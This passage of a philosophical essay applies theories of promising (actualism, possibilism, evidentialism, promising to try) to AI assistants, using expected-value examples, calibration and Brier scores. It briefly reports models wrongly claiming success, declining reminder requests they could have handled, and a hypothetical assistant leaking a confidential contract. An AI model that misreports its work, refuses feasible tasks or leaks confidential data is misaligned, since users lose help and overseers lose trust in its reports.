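Critics of securitism say that it still excuses people whose faults are too deep for a resolution to overcome. Partly to meet this complaint, Timmerman and Yishai Cohen proposed hybridism in 2016, which distinguishes two moral "oughts". In one sense, Procrastinate ought to do the best he can over time, which is to accept and write the review. In another sense, which takes account of how he would really behave, he ought to decline. This explains why we might advise him to decline and still think badly of him for having to. The drawback is that hybridism gives him two conflicting answers when he has to choose whether to accept.

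### A report every Friday

Suppose a manager asks an assistant each Monday to promise her a sales report by Friday. A kept promise is worth 10. A broken one costs 30, because she goes into a meeting with nothing to show. If the assistant declines, she makes other plans, and the result is worth 0. If q is the probability that the assistant keeps the promise once it has made it, the expected value of promising is

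10q − 30(1 − q) = 40q − 30

which is positive only if q is above 75%. At 80% a promise is worth 2 on average, and at 70% it is worth −2.

To apply actualism, we need to know what would happen if the assistant promised. Most writers assume that there is always a fact about what an agent would do, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the debate doesn't depend on this assumption. When a random draw helps determine what the assistant does, there may be no such fact. Portmore gives the example of a gambler who passes up his turn to throw the dice. There may be no fact about what he would have rolled. Portmore therefore states actualism in terms of "prospects", which are probability distributions over the ways things could turn out. The actualist then compares a 70% chance of a report with the certainty of no report.

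The verdicts in the table apply if the assistant's failures are its own free choices and nothing it can do on Monday would make those failures rarer.

| View | Professor Procrastinate | Assistant that delivers 70% of the time | Assistant that delivers 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | Accept | Promise | Promise |
| Actualism | Decline | Decline | Promise |
| Securitism | Decline | Decline | Promise |
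| Hybridism | Ideally accept and write; in practice decline | Ideally promise and deliver; in practice decline | Promise |

Under possibilism, the assistant should promise even if it delivered only 1% of the time, as long as it could deliver. The objection that possibilism leads to disaster is weaker when the outcome is uncertain, because Procrastinate's acceptance is certain to end badly, while a promise from an assistant that delivers 70% of the time usually ends well. But over a hundred promises the assistant would gain 700 points and lose 900, so following possibilism is still a mistake on average.

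The complaint against actualism still applies when keeping a promise is a matter of chance. Under actualism, an assistant whose rate of keeping promises falls from 76% to 74% no longer has a duty to take on the report, even if the drop is its own fault.

Fixing the random seed would not help the assistant decide whether to promise. If the seed and Friday's context were both settled in advance, there would be a fact about whether it would deliver. Actualism in its original form would then require it to promise in the cases where it would deliver, about seven in ten, and decline in the others. But on Monday it couldn't tell which kind of case it was in, so it would still have to go by the probability.

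The 75% threshold depends on the stakes. It rises to 87.5% if a colleague could produce a report worth 5 whenever the assistant declines. If the assistant can be counted on to warn the manager on Thursday when no report is coming, the loss from a failure might be only 10, and the threshold falls to 50%. If one promise covers four weeks, with the original stakes applying to the month as a whole and any missing report counting as a breach, the assistant needs about a 93% chance of delivering each report, assuming that the weeks are independent.

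Declining is not always the safe choice either. An assistant that delivers 95% of the time gives up 8 points on average each time it declines. Some of the models that Tang and colleagues tested made this kind of mistake when they turned down requests for reminders they could have set.

Actualists and securitists disagree when the assistant could improve its chances of keeping a promise. Suppose it can schedule a program on Monday that raises its keep rate to 95%, but it isn't going to. For an actualist, a promise is still worth −2, so the assistant ought to decline. For a securitist, it ought to both promise and schedule the program, since it can do this immediately and the combination is worth 8. The securitist is right here, because otherwise the assistant, like Malice, would escape a duty merely because it wasn't going to do something easy.

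### A choice or a limit?

Possibilists can take probabilities into account too, but only for things that the agent doesn't control. Suppose the assistant misses three reports in ten because the sales database is down on those Fridays. A possibilist will agree that a promise is worth −2 and that the assistant should decline. If the assistant misses them because it chooses easier work, the possibilist ignores those choices and counts the promise as worth 10.

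It therefore matters a great deal whether a model's failures are free choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that a person may later fail to do something because of bad character, ignorance, clumsiness or an inability to understand the task. It concentrates on bad character because that causes most of the disagreement. A model's failures may more often have the other causes.

Portmore describes a man called Safar, who can save a thousand lives by entering a safe's seven-digit combination correctly on the first attempt. He could press each correct digit if he intended to at the right moment. But he can keep only one digit in mind at a time, and nobody will prompt him, so he will fail even if someone tells him the whole combination now. Traditional possibilism implies that opening the safe is an option for him and that he ought to do it. Portmore finds this absurd. An assistant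 whose promise will have dropped out of its context by Friday is much like Safar. It could write every sentence of the report, but nothing in its context on Friday will prompt it to start.

Other failures look more like choices. Suppose the promise and the sales figures are both in the context on Friday, but the assistant works on something else. If it would deliver more often when more depended on the report, the possibilist can fairly object to excusing it. If no reason would make it deliver more often, the failures are better understood as a limit on what it can do. Portmore says something similar about imaginary young children who always eat one marshmallow now instead of waiting fifteen minutes for two. They would wait if they intended to, but if they can't respond to the reason for waiting, they have no duty to wait.

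The assistant that promises on Monday may not control even a free choice made on Friday, especially if Friday's work happens in a separate conversation. As the dispute about virtual instances showed, it isn't clear that the two conversations involve the same agent. Portmore has a version of the Procrastinate case that raises this problem. After the invitation arrives, the professor goes through something like teletransportation. The person who goes in ("Pre") has to answer the invitation and the person who comes out ("Post") would have to write the review, but it is unclear whether they are the same person.

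On traditional possibilism, Pre ought to accept if Post is the same person and decline if he isn't. Portmore objects that the editor wants a review, and what matters is whether anything Pre can do now would get Post to write it. His objection is a strong reason to prefer a view like his for language models. Before it answers the manager, the assistant has to work out whether a note or a scheduled program will get the report written, which it can do without solving the problem of its own identity.

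All of these views concern whether to make the promise, and none of them releases the assistant from a promise it has already made. If Procrastinate foolishly accepts and the book arrives, writing the review becomes the best thing he can do, so actualists and possibilists agree that he should write it. Likewise, an assistant that should have declined on Monday still ought to deliver on Friday if it can.

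### Promising in order to be obliged

In the sales example, the 10 points for a kept promise represent what the report is worth to the manager. One might want to add something for the keeping of the promise itself. Smith (1997), in *A Paradox of Promising*, argues that this would be a mistake. (Holly Smith also published the original version of the Procrastinate case.)

Her example is Dean Baker, who has money for one temporary teacher. If she gives it to the Classics department, they will hold a fair search and hire her cousin. Other departments need the teacher more, so funding Classics is worth 2 and funding another department is worth 8. But Baker can promise the money to Classics. The table shows the value of each option if breaking a promise subtracts 10, first with a bonus of 10 for keeping a promise and then without the bonus.

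| Course of action | With a bonus for keeping | Without a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Promise Classics the money and pay it | 12 | 2 |
| Promise Classics the money and fund another department | −2 | −2 |
| Promise nothing and fund Classics | 2 | 2 |
| Promise nothing and fund another department | 8 | 8 |

With the bonus for keeping a promise, Baker's best course is to make the promise and keep it. She would then have a duty to make the promise, as well as a duty to do the inferior thing once she had promised it. Smith calls this "bootstrapping". She avoids it by dropping the bonus, so that breaking a promise counts against an act but keeping one adds nothing. Baker then ought to promise nothing and fund another department. If she wrongly makes the promise anyway, she ought to keep it, since keeping it has a value of 2 and breaking it has a value of −2. Smith accepts this result because she thinks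 a wrongful promise can create a duty, just as injuring somebody creates a duty to pay compensation.

A critic could ask why breaking a promise is bad in itself if keeping one isn't good in itself. In *Promising to Do Wrong*, Lin imagines that Sandra promises her secretary that she will go to the grocery store on Saturday, but mixes up the days and goes on Sunday. The mistake hardly affects the secretary, and Lin thinks that breaking her word doesn't in itself make what Sandra did any worse. The example isn't decisive, because the secretary might still expect an apology. Lin proposes that a promise adds nothing in favour of the promised act but makes it harder to justify doing anything else. In his version of the case, Baker does wrong whichever department she funds after promising. Smith and Lin therefore agree that merely promising an act adds nothing in its favour.

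This affects which promises to give. If the assistant adds a bonus of 5 for keeping its word, the expected value of promising the report at a 70% keep rate rises from −2 to 1.5. The promise now looks worth making, although the report is no better and no more likely to arrive. An operator who rewards an assistant for every kept promise would have the same problem and would also encourage the assistant to promise things that nobody needs. An assistant could promise to spend the afternoon on an easy task and then cite that promise to turn down an urgent one.

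Smith accepts that it can be right to promise an act that would otherwise be inferior. In another of her examples, Dean Allen attracts an outstanding head of chemistry, Marilyn Jones, by promising her three new posts that other departments need more. Making and keeping this promise is worth 16 in total, compared with 11 for the best option without it. Unlike Baker's promise, Allen's promise itself does a lot of good, because it persuades Jones to come.

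But that is dangerous if the promisor is unreliable. On Smith's figures, promising Jones the posts and then breaking the promise is still worth 7, since the university has gained a new head of department. If Allen keeps his word with probability q, promising is worth

16q + 7(1 − q) = 7 + 9q

which is more than 11 if q is above about 44%. By expected value alone, a dean who is as likely as not to break his word ought to give it. Jones would have good reason to object if she accepted the job because she thought the posts were practically certain. The calculation includes some of the harm of a breach, but it doesn't ask whether she knew the odds when she accepted. Allen owes her an honest estimate as well, which he can give only if he has some evidence about himself.

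## What must an agent know about itself before it promises, and is promising to try enough?

Dean Allen owed Jones an honest estimate of whether he would keep his word. Philosophers disagree about how confident someone must be of keeping a promise before they may make it. *The Promising Puzzle* explains why this is hard to settle. People often fail to stay faithful, be on time or quit smoking, yet promises to do these things are among the most important they make. If we may promise only what our evidence suggests we will do, we should make few such promises, but if we may make them anyway, we risk misleading the people who rely on us.

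### The lover who promises to wait

The person you love is going overseas to fight in a war, and you are wondering whether to promise to wait. You know that people tend to break this promise, and you have no reason to think you are different. The case comes from Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*. Two plausible principles conflict here, which Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, states roughly as follows:

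- **The evidentialist principle:** if we have evidence that something is likely to be false, we should not believe it.
- **The sincerity condition:** a promise is sincere only if the promisor believes that he will do what he promises.

Suppose you promise to wait when your evidence suggests you are likely to fail. If you believe that you will wait, you go against your evidence, and if you don't believe it, your promise is insincere. Failure can count as "likely" here even when success is more probable. For example, a train with a 66% chance of being on time is likely enough to be late that you shouldn't simply believe it will be on time. You also can't answer that giving your word will ensure you wait, because the risk of failure already takes the promise into account.

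Evidentialists about promising conclude that you should not promise to do something when the evidence suggests you may well fail. D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, defend this view by arguing that a promise invites somebody to rely on you. You could promise to wait for a partner if you had a plan for staying faithful that other people lacked, but then you would no longer be promising against the evidence. D'Cruz and Kalef allow exceptions in emergencies, such as when a child will jump from a burning building only if you promise to catch her. You may then promise even if you might well drop her.

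Marušić rejects the evidentialist principle for matters that are up to us. In *evidence agency and bad faith*, he told Marshall that an observer can only predict whether you will wait, but you can decide to, based on your reasons for waiting. If you consult statistics about other couples to find out what you will do, you treat your own choice as something that will merely happen to you. He compares this to what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith, the denial of one's freedom.

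He thinks the evidence still matters. Suppose you have an 80% chance of getting a marathon place in a lottery, and an 80% chance of running if you get one. An observer would put your chance of running at 64%. You can't decide to win the lottery, so your decision has to be conditional on getting a place. But it would make no sense to decide to run on condition that you run. For you, the second 80% is a sign of how hard the marathon will be, and it should affect whether you think the effort is worthwhile and how you train.

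D'Cruz and Kalef accept much of this for decisions. A lover who is only deciding whether to wait may avoid thinking about her chances, because that could weaken her resolve. But when she promises, she asks someone else to plan around her success, and he needs the information she is avoiding. The reply in Marshall's interview is that somebody who trusts you believes *you*, instead of treating your promise as one more piece of evidence. Marušić adds that the promisee must still take your trustworthiness into account. It is hard to see how the promisee could do that without considering how often you, or people like you, keep such promises.

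### "I promise, but I don't know whether I will"

In *Moorean Promises*, Beddor sets a stricter standard, that one should promise only what one knows one will do. His main evidence is that it sounds absurd to say "I promise to mow your lawn, but I don't know whether I will." Similar sentences sound just as bad to speakers of Vietnamese, Afrikaans, Serbian, Mandarin and Japanese. A promise therefore seems to convey more than an intention, since a co-author can naturally say that she intends to finish her revisions by Friday but doesn't know whether she will.

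People also treat ignorance as reason enough not to promise. In 1973, the Vietnamese negotiator Lê Đức Thọ pressed Henry Kissinger to promise that landmines would be removed faster. Kissinger answered, "I can't promise what I don't know."

Beddor also supports his rule with lotteries. Even if your ticket has only one chance in ten thousand of winning, it seems wrong to state flatly that it will lose. Likewise, if the winner of a lottery is put to death, you are in no position to promise your family that you won't win. The odds are the same in the earlier variation on van Inwagen's example, where he has a 0.9999 chance of keeping a friend's secret. Most friends would accept his promise, but under Beddor's rule he apparently shouldn't give it if he knows the odds. One possible explanation for the difference is that keeping a secret is under his control and winning a lottery isn't. Beddor replies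 that this kind of explanation accounts for his examples only if having control over something includes knowing whether one will do it.

The obvious objection is that the rule is too strict. Suppose you promise to attend a recital and kidnappers prevent you. You didn't know that you would attend, because you didn't attend, yet your promise doesn't seem wrong. Beddor offers two answers. You may have broken the rule blamelessly, like a driver who speeds because of a faulty speedometer. Or the rule may require only a reasonable belief that one knows. He also grants that a smoker may have good reason to promise his wife that he will quit, since the promise could help him succeed. But a good reason to make a promise doesn't make the promise proper, just as being paid a million dollars to assert that it will rain tomorrow wouldn't make that assertion proper.

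The rule concerns when to make promises, not when they bind. Beddor agrees that a faulty promise is still a promise.

As Beddor reports her view, Alida Liberman thinks you should not promise something if you seriously doubt your own abilities or strength of will, but you may still be able to promise it if you only doubt whether circumstances will allow it. Beddor tests this with the example of Jesse, whose airline is often late and whose mother wants to know when he will arrive. Beddor thinks Jesse shouldn't promise to arrive by five, but should promise to take a flight due at five and add that he can't guarantee it will be on time.

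Liberman and Marušić both distinguish doubts about the world from doubts about the will, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions. The table shows what each recommends when there is a significant chance of failure.

| View | Doubt about outside events | Doubt about one's own resolve |
|---|---|---|
| D’Cruz and Kalef | Promise to try | Promise to try, unless a plan changes the odds |
| Beddor | Promise only what you know you will do | Promise only what you know you will do |
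| Marušić | Make the promise conditional, or promise to try | Promise outright if it is important enough |
| Liberman | An outright promise may be acceptable | Do not promise |

### Promising to try

Pruss (2020) regards promising and promising to try as different kinds of speech act and thinks both are useful. D'Cruz and Kalef give several examples of how promising to try is useful. If a friend promises to try to collect you from the station at five, he suggests that there is a real chance he won't be there. If his old car often won't start, promising outright would be irresponsible, and by saying "I'll try" he warns you to have another way home. He doesn't mean the chance of an earthquake, which would release him from an ordinary promise too.

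An Olympic luger's young daughter begs her to promise to win the gold medal. The luger is completely committed, but she can promise only to try because she doesn't control how well the others race. In another example, a piano teacher demands that his student promise to practise for three hours a day. The main threat to keeping that promise is the student's own resolve, but she may still promise only to try. She is entitled to decide how much of her effort the piano deserves, and it would be hard to list every exception in advance, such as a chemistry exam or a day when she stops improving after two hours.

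D'Cruz and Kalef quote Marušić's objection, which is a dilemma about a lover who promises to try to wait. If her promise requires her to resist temptation, she is promising something that the evidence suggests she may not do, which the evidentialist wanted to avoid. If it doesn't, she has promised little more than to wait unless she meets somebody else. In *What's wrong with promising to try?*, Marušić (2017) adds that such promises present a possible choice as if it depended on circumstances, although nothing can make you stop trying to be faithful in the way that a train can make you late.

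The dilemma is weaker outside romance. The piano student's commitment is limited, and her teacher has no right to a total one. The first half of the dilemma also doesn't show that a promise to try is pointless when it does require resisting temptation. D'Cruz and Kalef describe a child at confession who promises to try never to lie again. She means to resist every temptation, but she doesn't ask anyone to count on her never lying. They concede that it can be very hard to tell whether somebody has tried her hardest, so a person who fails has an easy excuse.

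Marušić's complaint does fit their example of a car salesman who takes your deposit on Friday and promises to "try" to hold the car until Monday. Holding the car takes little effort. He says "try" because he wants to be free to sell it to someone else.

### Phoning your mother and keeping a secret

Evidence about yourself can also affect what you do, not only what you promise. In *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, White (2020) gives the example of deciding whether to phone your mother on Mother's Day. Calling would be nice if you were kind to her, but your conversations usually end with you saying something cruel, so arguably you shouldn't call. This can look evasive, since you could call and be kind. Schwenkler and Bierson, in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, think it is acceptable to send a card instead.

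They contrast this with White's case of Pierre, whose friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal this one eventually, so he decides to reveal it now, while he can gain something by it. The law firm's assistant could reason in the same way. With a 2% leak rate, it has about a 98% chance of leaking the contract at least once in two hundred independent requests, so it might as well send the contract to the first stranger who offers something in return. Everybody will agree that this argument is terrible, but it is harder to explain why it differs from sending a card.

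White explains this by comparing an ideal course of action, a safe one and a disastrous one. A reason for preferring the safe course to the disastrous one counts only if it isn't also a reason for preferring the safe course to the ideal one. You send a card to avoid hurting your mother, and that reason counts because a kind phone call wouldn't hurt her either. Pierre's reason for telling the secret now doesn't count, because keeping it forever would also deprive him of what he gains by telling it. He would be using his own weakness as an excuse to take that gain.

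Schwenkler and Bierson object that White's view excludes too many reasons. Suppose a billionaire will give a fortune to charity if you complete a marathon, but you doubt you will do the training, and registering would mean missing your child's piano recital. On White's view, the recital can't count in favour of declining, because it would also be a reason to decline if you were sure to finish. They find this incredible. Their own explanation, taken from Elizabeth Anscombe, is that a duty such as keeping a secret excludes certain reasons from consideration. Pierre doesn't have to weigh the fun of telling the secret against his duty, whether or not he is going to betray his friend later.

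A promise can leave you free to act on some predictions about your own behaviour. If you promised to attend an anniversary party and then learn that it is in a Las Vegas casino, where you would probably gamble away your family's savings, you may stay at home. Similarly, the assistant can treat its known leak rate as a reason to ask the firm to move the contract out of its reach, but not as a reason to leak.

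### Does a random draw belong to the world or to the will?

For Liberman and Marušić, whether the assistant may promise secrecy depends on how we classify the random draws that cause its leaks. If the draws count as part of the outside world, Liberman may permit an outright promise, while Marušić would want the assistant to add a condition or promise only to try. If they count as part of the assistant's will, Marušić may permit the promise, but Liberman forbids it.

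On Marušić's definition, which Schwenkler and Bierson quote, an act is "entirely up to us" if failing to do it would mean that we hadn't tried hard enough or long enough. The lover who leaves has stopped trying to wait. When a random draw makes the assistant begin a reply with "Certainly" instead of "Sorry", it may not have stopped trying to do anything, since the text and the scores were the same as in the runs where it declined. Marušić told Marshall, in a phrase he borrows from Richard Holton, that temptation works through our agency and not around it. A bad draw seems to work around whatever agency the assistant has, so his defence of promising against the evidence doesn't cover such a draw.

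The defence fits better if the assistant leaks mainly when a stranger offers it something, because it might then resemble someone who gives in to temptation. But a person who decides to resist can expect the decision to last, whereas a model's decision affects a later reply only if something, such as the context, carries it forward. The engineers also measured the 98% with the promise already in the context, so the figure already includes the effect of any resolve the promise added.

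It would be strange to treat the draws as part of the outside world, like the weather that delays Jesse's flight, because the employee wanted protection from the assistant's own lapses. Her risk is also the same however philosophers classify its source. The evidentialist view is therefore more useful when the assistant is deciding what to tell her, because it depends only on the size of the risk. The classification may matter later, when she decides how much to blame the assistant.

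Other people would consider the leak rate before trusting the assistant, which gives the assistant another reason to consider it too. Schwenkler and Bierson imagine that you are offered a well-paid job as a firefighter but are more cowardly than the next candidate. If you were choosing between two other people for the job, you would consider their cowardice, so you should also consider your own.

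Beddor's rule is very strict for a model whose replies involve random draws. To illustrate how we can know about the future, he uses a simple theory on which a justified belief is knowledge if it is true in all nearby possibilities where one holds it on the same basis. The two runs in which the assistant leaks differ from the others only by a random draw, so it is hard to imagine nearer possibilities. The assistant therefore can't know that it will decline. Reducing the leak rate to one in a billion makes the leak rarer but arguably no more distant, in which case the assistant could never promise anything. People would have the same problem if human decisions involve any chance. Defenders of the rule could say that a possibility with a small enough chance counts as distant, but they would then have to say how small, much as evidentialists have to say what chance of failure is "significant".

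*Prediction and Decision* (2026) is more lenient. It argues that people are entitled by default to rely on their own agency, and so can move directly from their reasons to a decision, until they are shown to be wrong. If this applied to models, an assistant with no track record could decide to keep a secret without first checking its reliability. The engineers' hundred runs would end that entitlement, but the assistant won't know about them unless somebody tells it.

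### What a model can find out about itself

Asking a model about itself is not a dependable substitute for such a record. The models Kang and colleagues tested all declared a firm commitment to the rules, though one broke them about twice as often as another. They were describing their commitment, not estimating a probability, so they might do better if asked for a percentage. But an agent that can't tell how its last task went, like the agents that wrongly reported success to Sediqin and colleagues, has a poor basis for predicting the next one.

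Tang and colleagues found that adding facts about a model's limits to its instructions can help. An operator can also add the measured rate at which the model keeps its promises for each kind of task, which the model can't work out from a single conversation.

Knowing which tasks are risky is much more useful than knowing an average success rate. Suppose an assistant always completes 80 of a manager's 100 tasks and has a 50% chance of completing each of the other 20, so it completes about 90. If it gives an estimate of 90% before every task, its estimates are *calibrated*, which means that things it rates 90% likely happen 90% of the time. A second assistant with the same abilities gives 100% before each of the 80 and 50% before each of the 20. Its estimates are also calibrated, but they distinguish the reliable tasks from the risky ones.

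The Brier score measures this difference. It is the average of

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the assistant completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The first assistant is expected to score 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and the second 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05. With the stakes from the earlier sales example, where a kept promise is worth 10 and a broken one costs 30, a manager who relies on the first assistant for everything gains 90 × 10 − 10 × 30 = 600. If she relies on the second only for the 80 safe tasks, she gains 800.

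By evidentialist standards, the first assistant perhaps shouldn't promise to do any of the tasks, because each seems to carry a 10% risk. The second can promise 80 of them outright. They are equally able to do the work, but the second can responsibly promise more because it knows more about itself.

### Four answers to the same request

Suppose a manager asks an assistant for a report by Friday. The assistant could promise the report, promise to try, give a probability of finishing on time, or decline to promise.

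| Answer | What the manager can rely on | What she can complain about |
|---|---|---|
| "I promise you'll have it by Friday." | Getting the report | Not getting it |
| "I promise to try." | An effort, so she needs another plan | A lack of effort, if she can detect it |
| "There's a 90% chance you'll have it." | The estimate | A careless or dishonest estimate |
| "I can't promise that." | Nothing | Nothing, unless the refusal misled her |

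"I promise to try" is often a poor choice for a model. A chatbot without a scheduler has no way to try to send someone a reminder tomorrow. If it has a scheduler, it is more like the car salesman and should set the reminder instead of promising to try. Models can also fail to try. In the simulated week described earlier, a model that had promised to try to watch the inbox would have broken that promise whenever it didn't look.

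The assistant can do better by promising particular steps, as Beddor advises Jesse to do. For example, it could schedule the report for Thursday night, confirm that the schedule is in place, and tell the manager what it has done and that the sales database might be down. She can check the schedule, but can't easily tell whether the assistant tried its best.

If the assistant gives her a probability, she can decide for herself whether it is high enough. If a missing report would be a nuisance, 90% may be plenty, but if she has to present the report to the board, she may want a backup. But a forecast gives her no right to the report. She would have a claim based on the number only if the assistant committed itself to a stated rate, as in the policy-level reading.

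The employee with the confidential contract might want both a promise and an estimate of the risk that the assistant will break it. If the assistant says "I promise to keep this private, but there's a 2% chance I'll send it to a stranger who asks", it sounds as absurd as Beddor's example about the lawn. But she can use the estimate to decide how far to rely on the promise, and she still has grounds for complaint if the contract leaks. The combination sounds absurd because someone who promises normally invites full reliance, and giving the odds of failure withdraws that invitation. The assistant could avoid this by saying that it accepts the obligation and that she should still take precautions. Beddor would probably still call the promise defective, but it would serve her better than a confident promise with no warning.

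Refusing to promise is the best answer when the risk is high and the employee has somewhere safer to keep the contract. The assistant should give its reason, because "I can't promise that" could mean that it lacks a tool, that strangers can trick it, or only that nothing is ever certain. If the employee mistakes a remote risk for a serious one, she may give up help she could have relied on.
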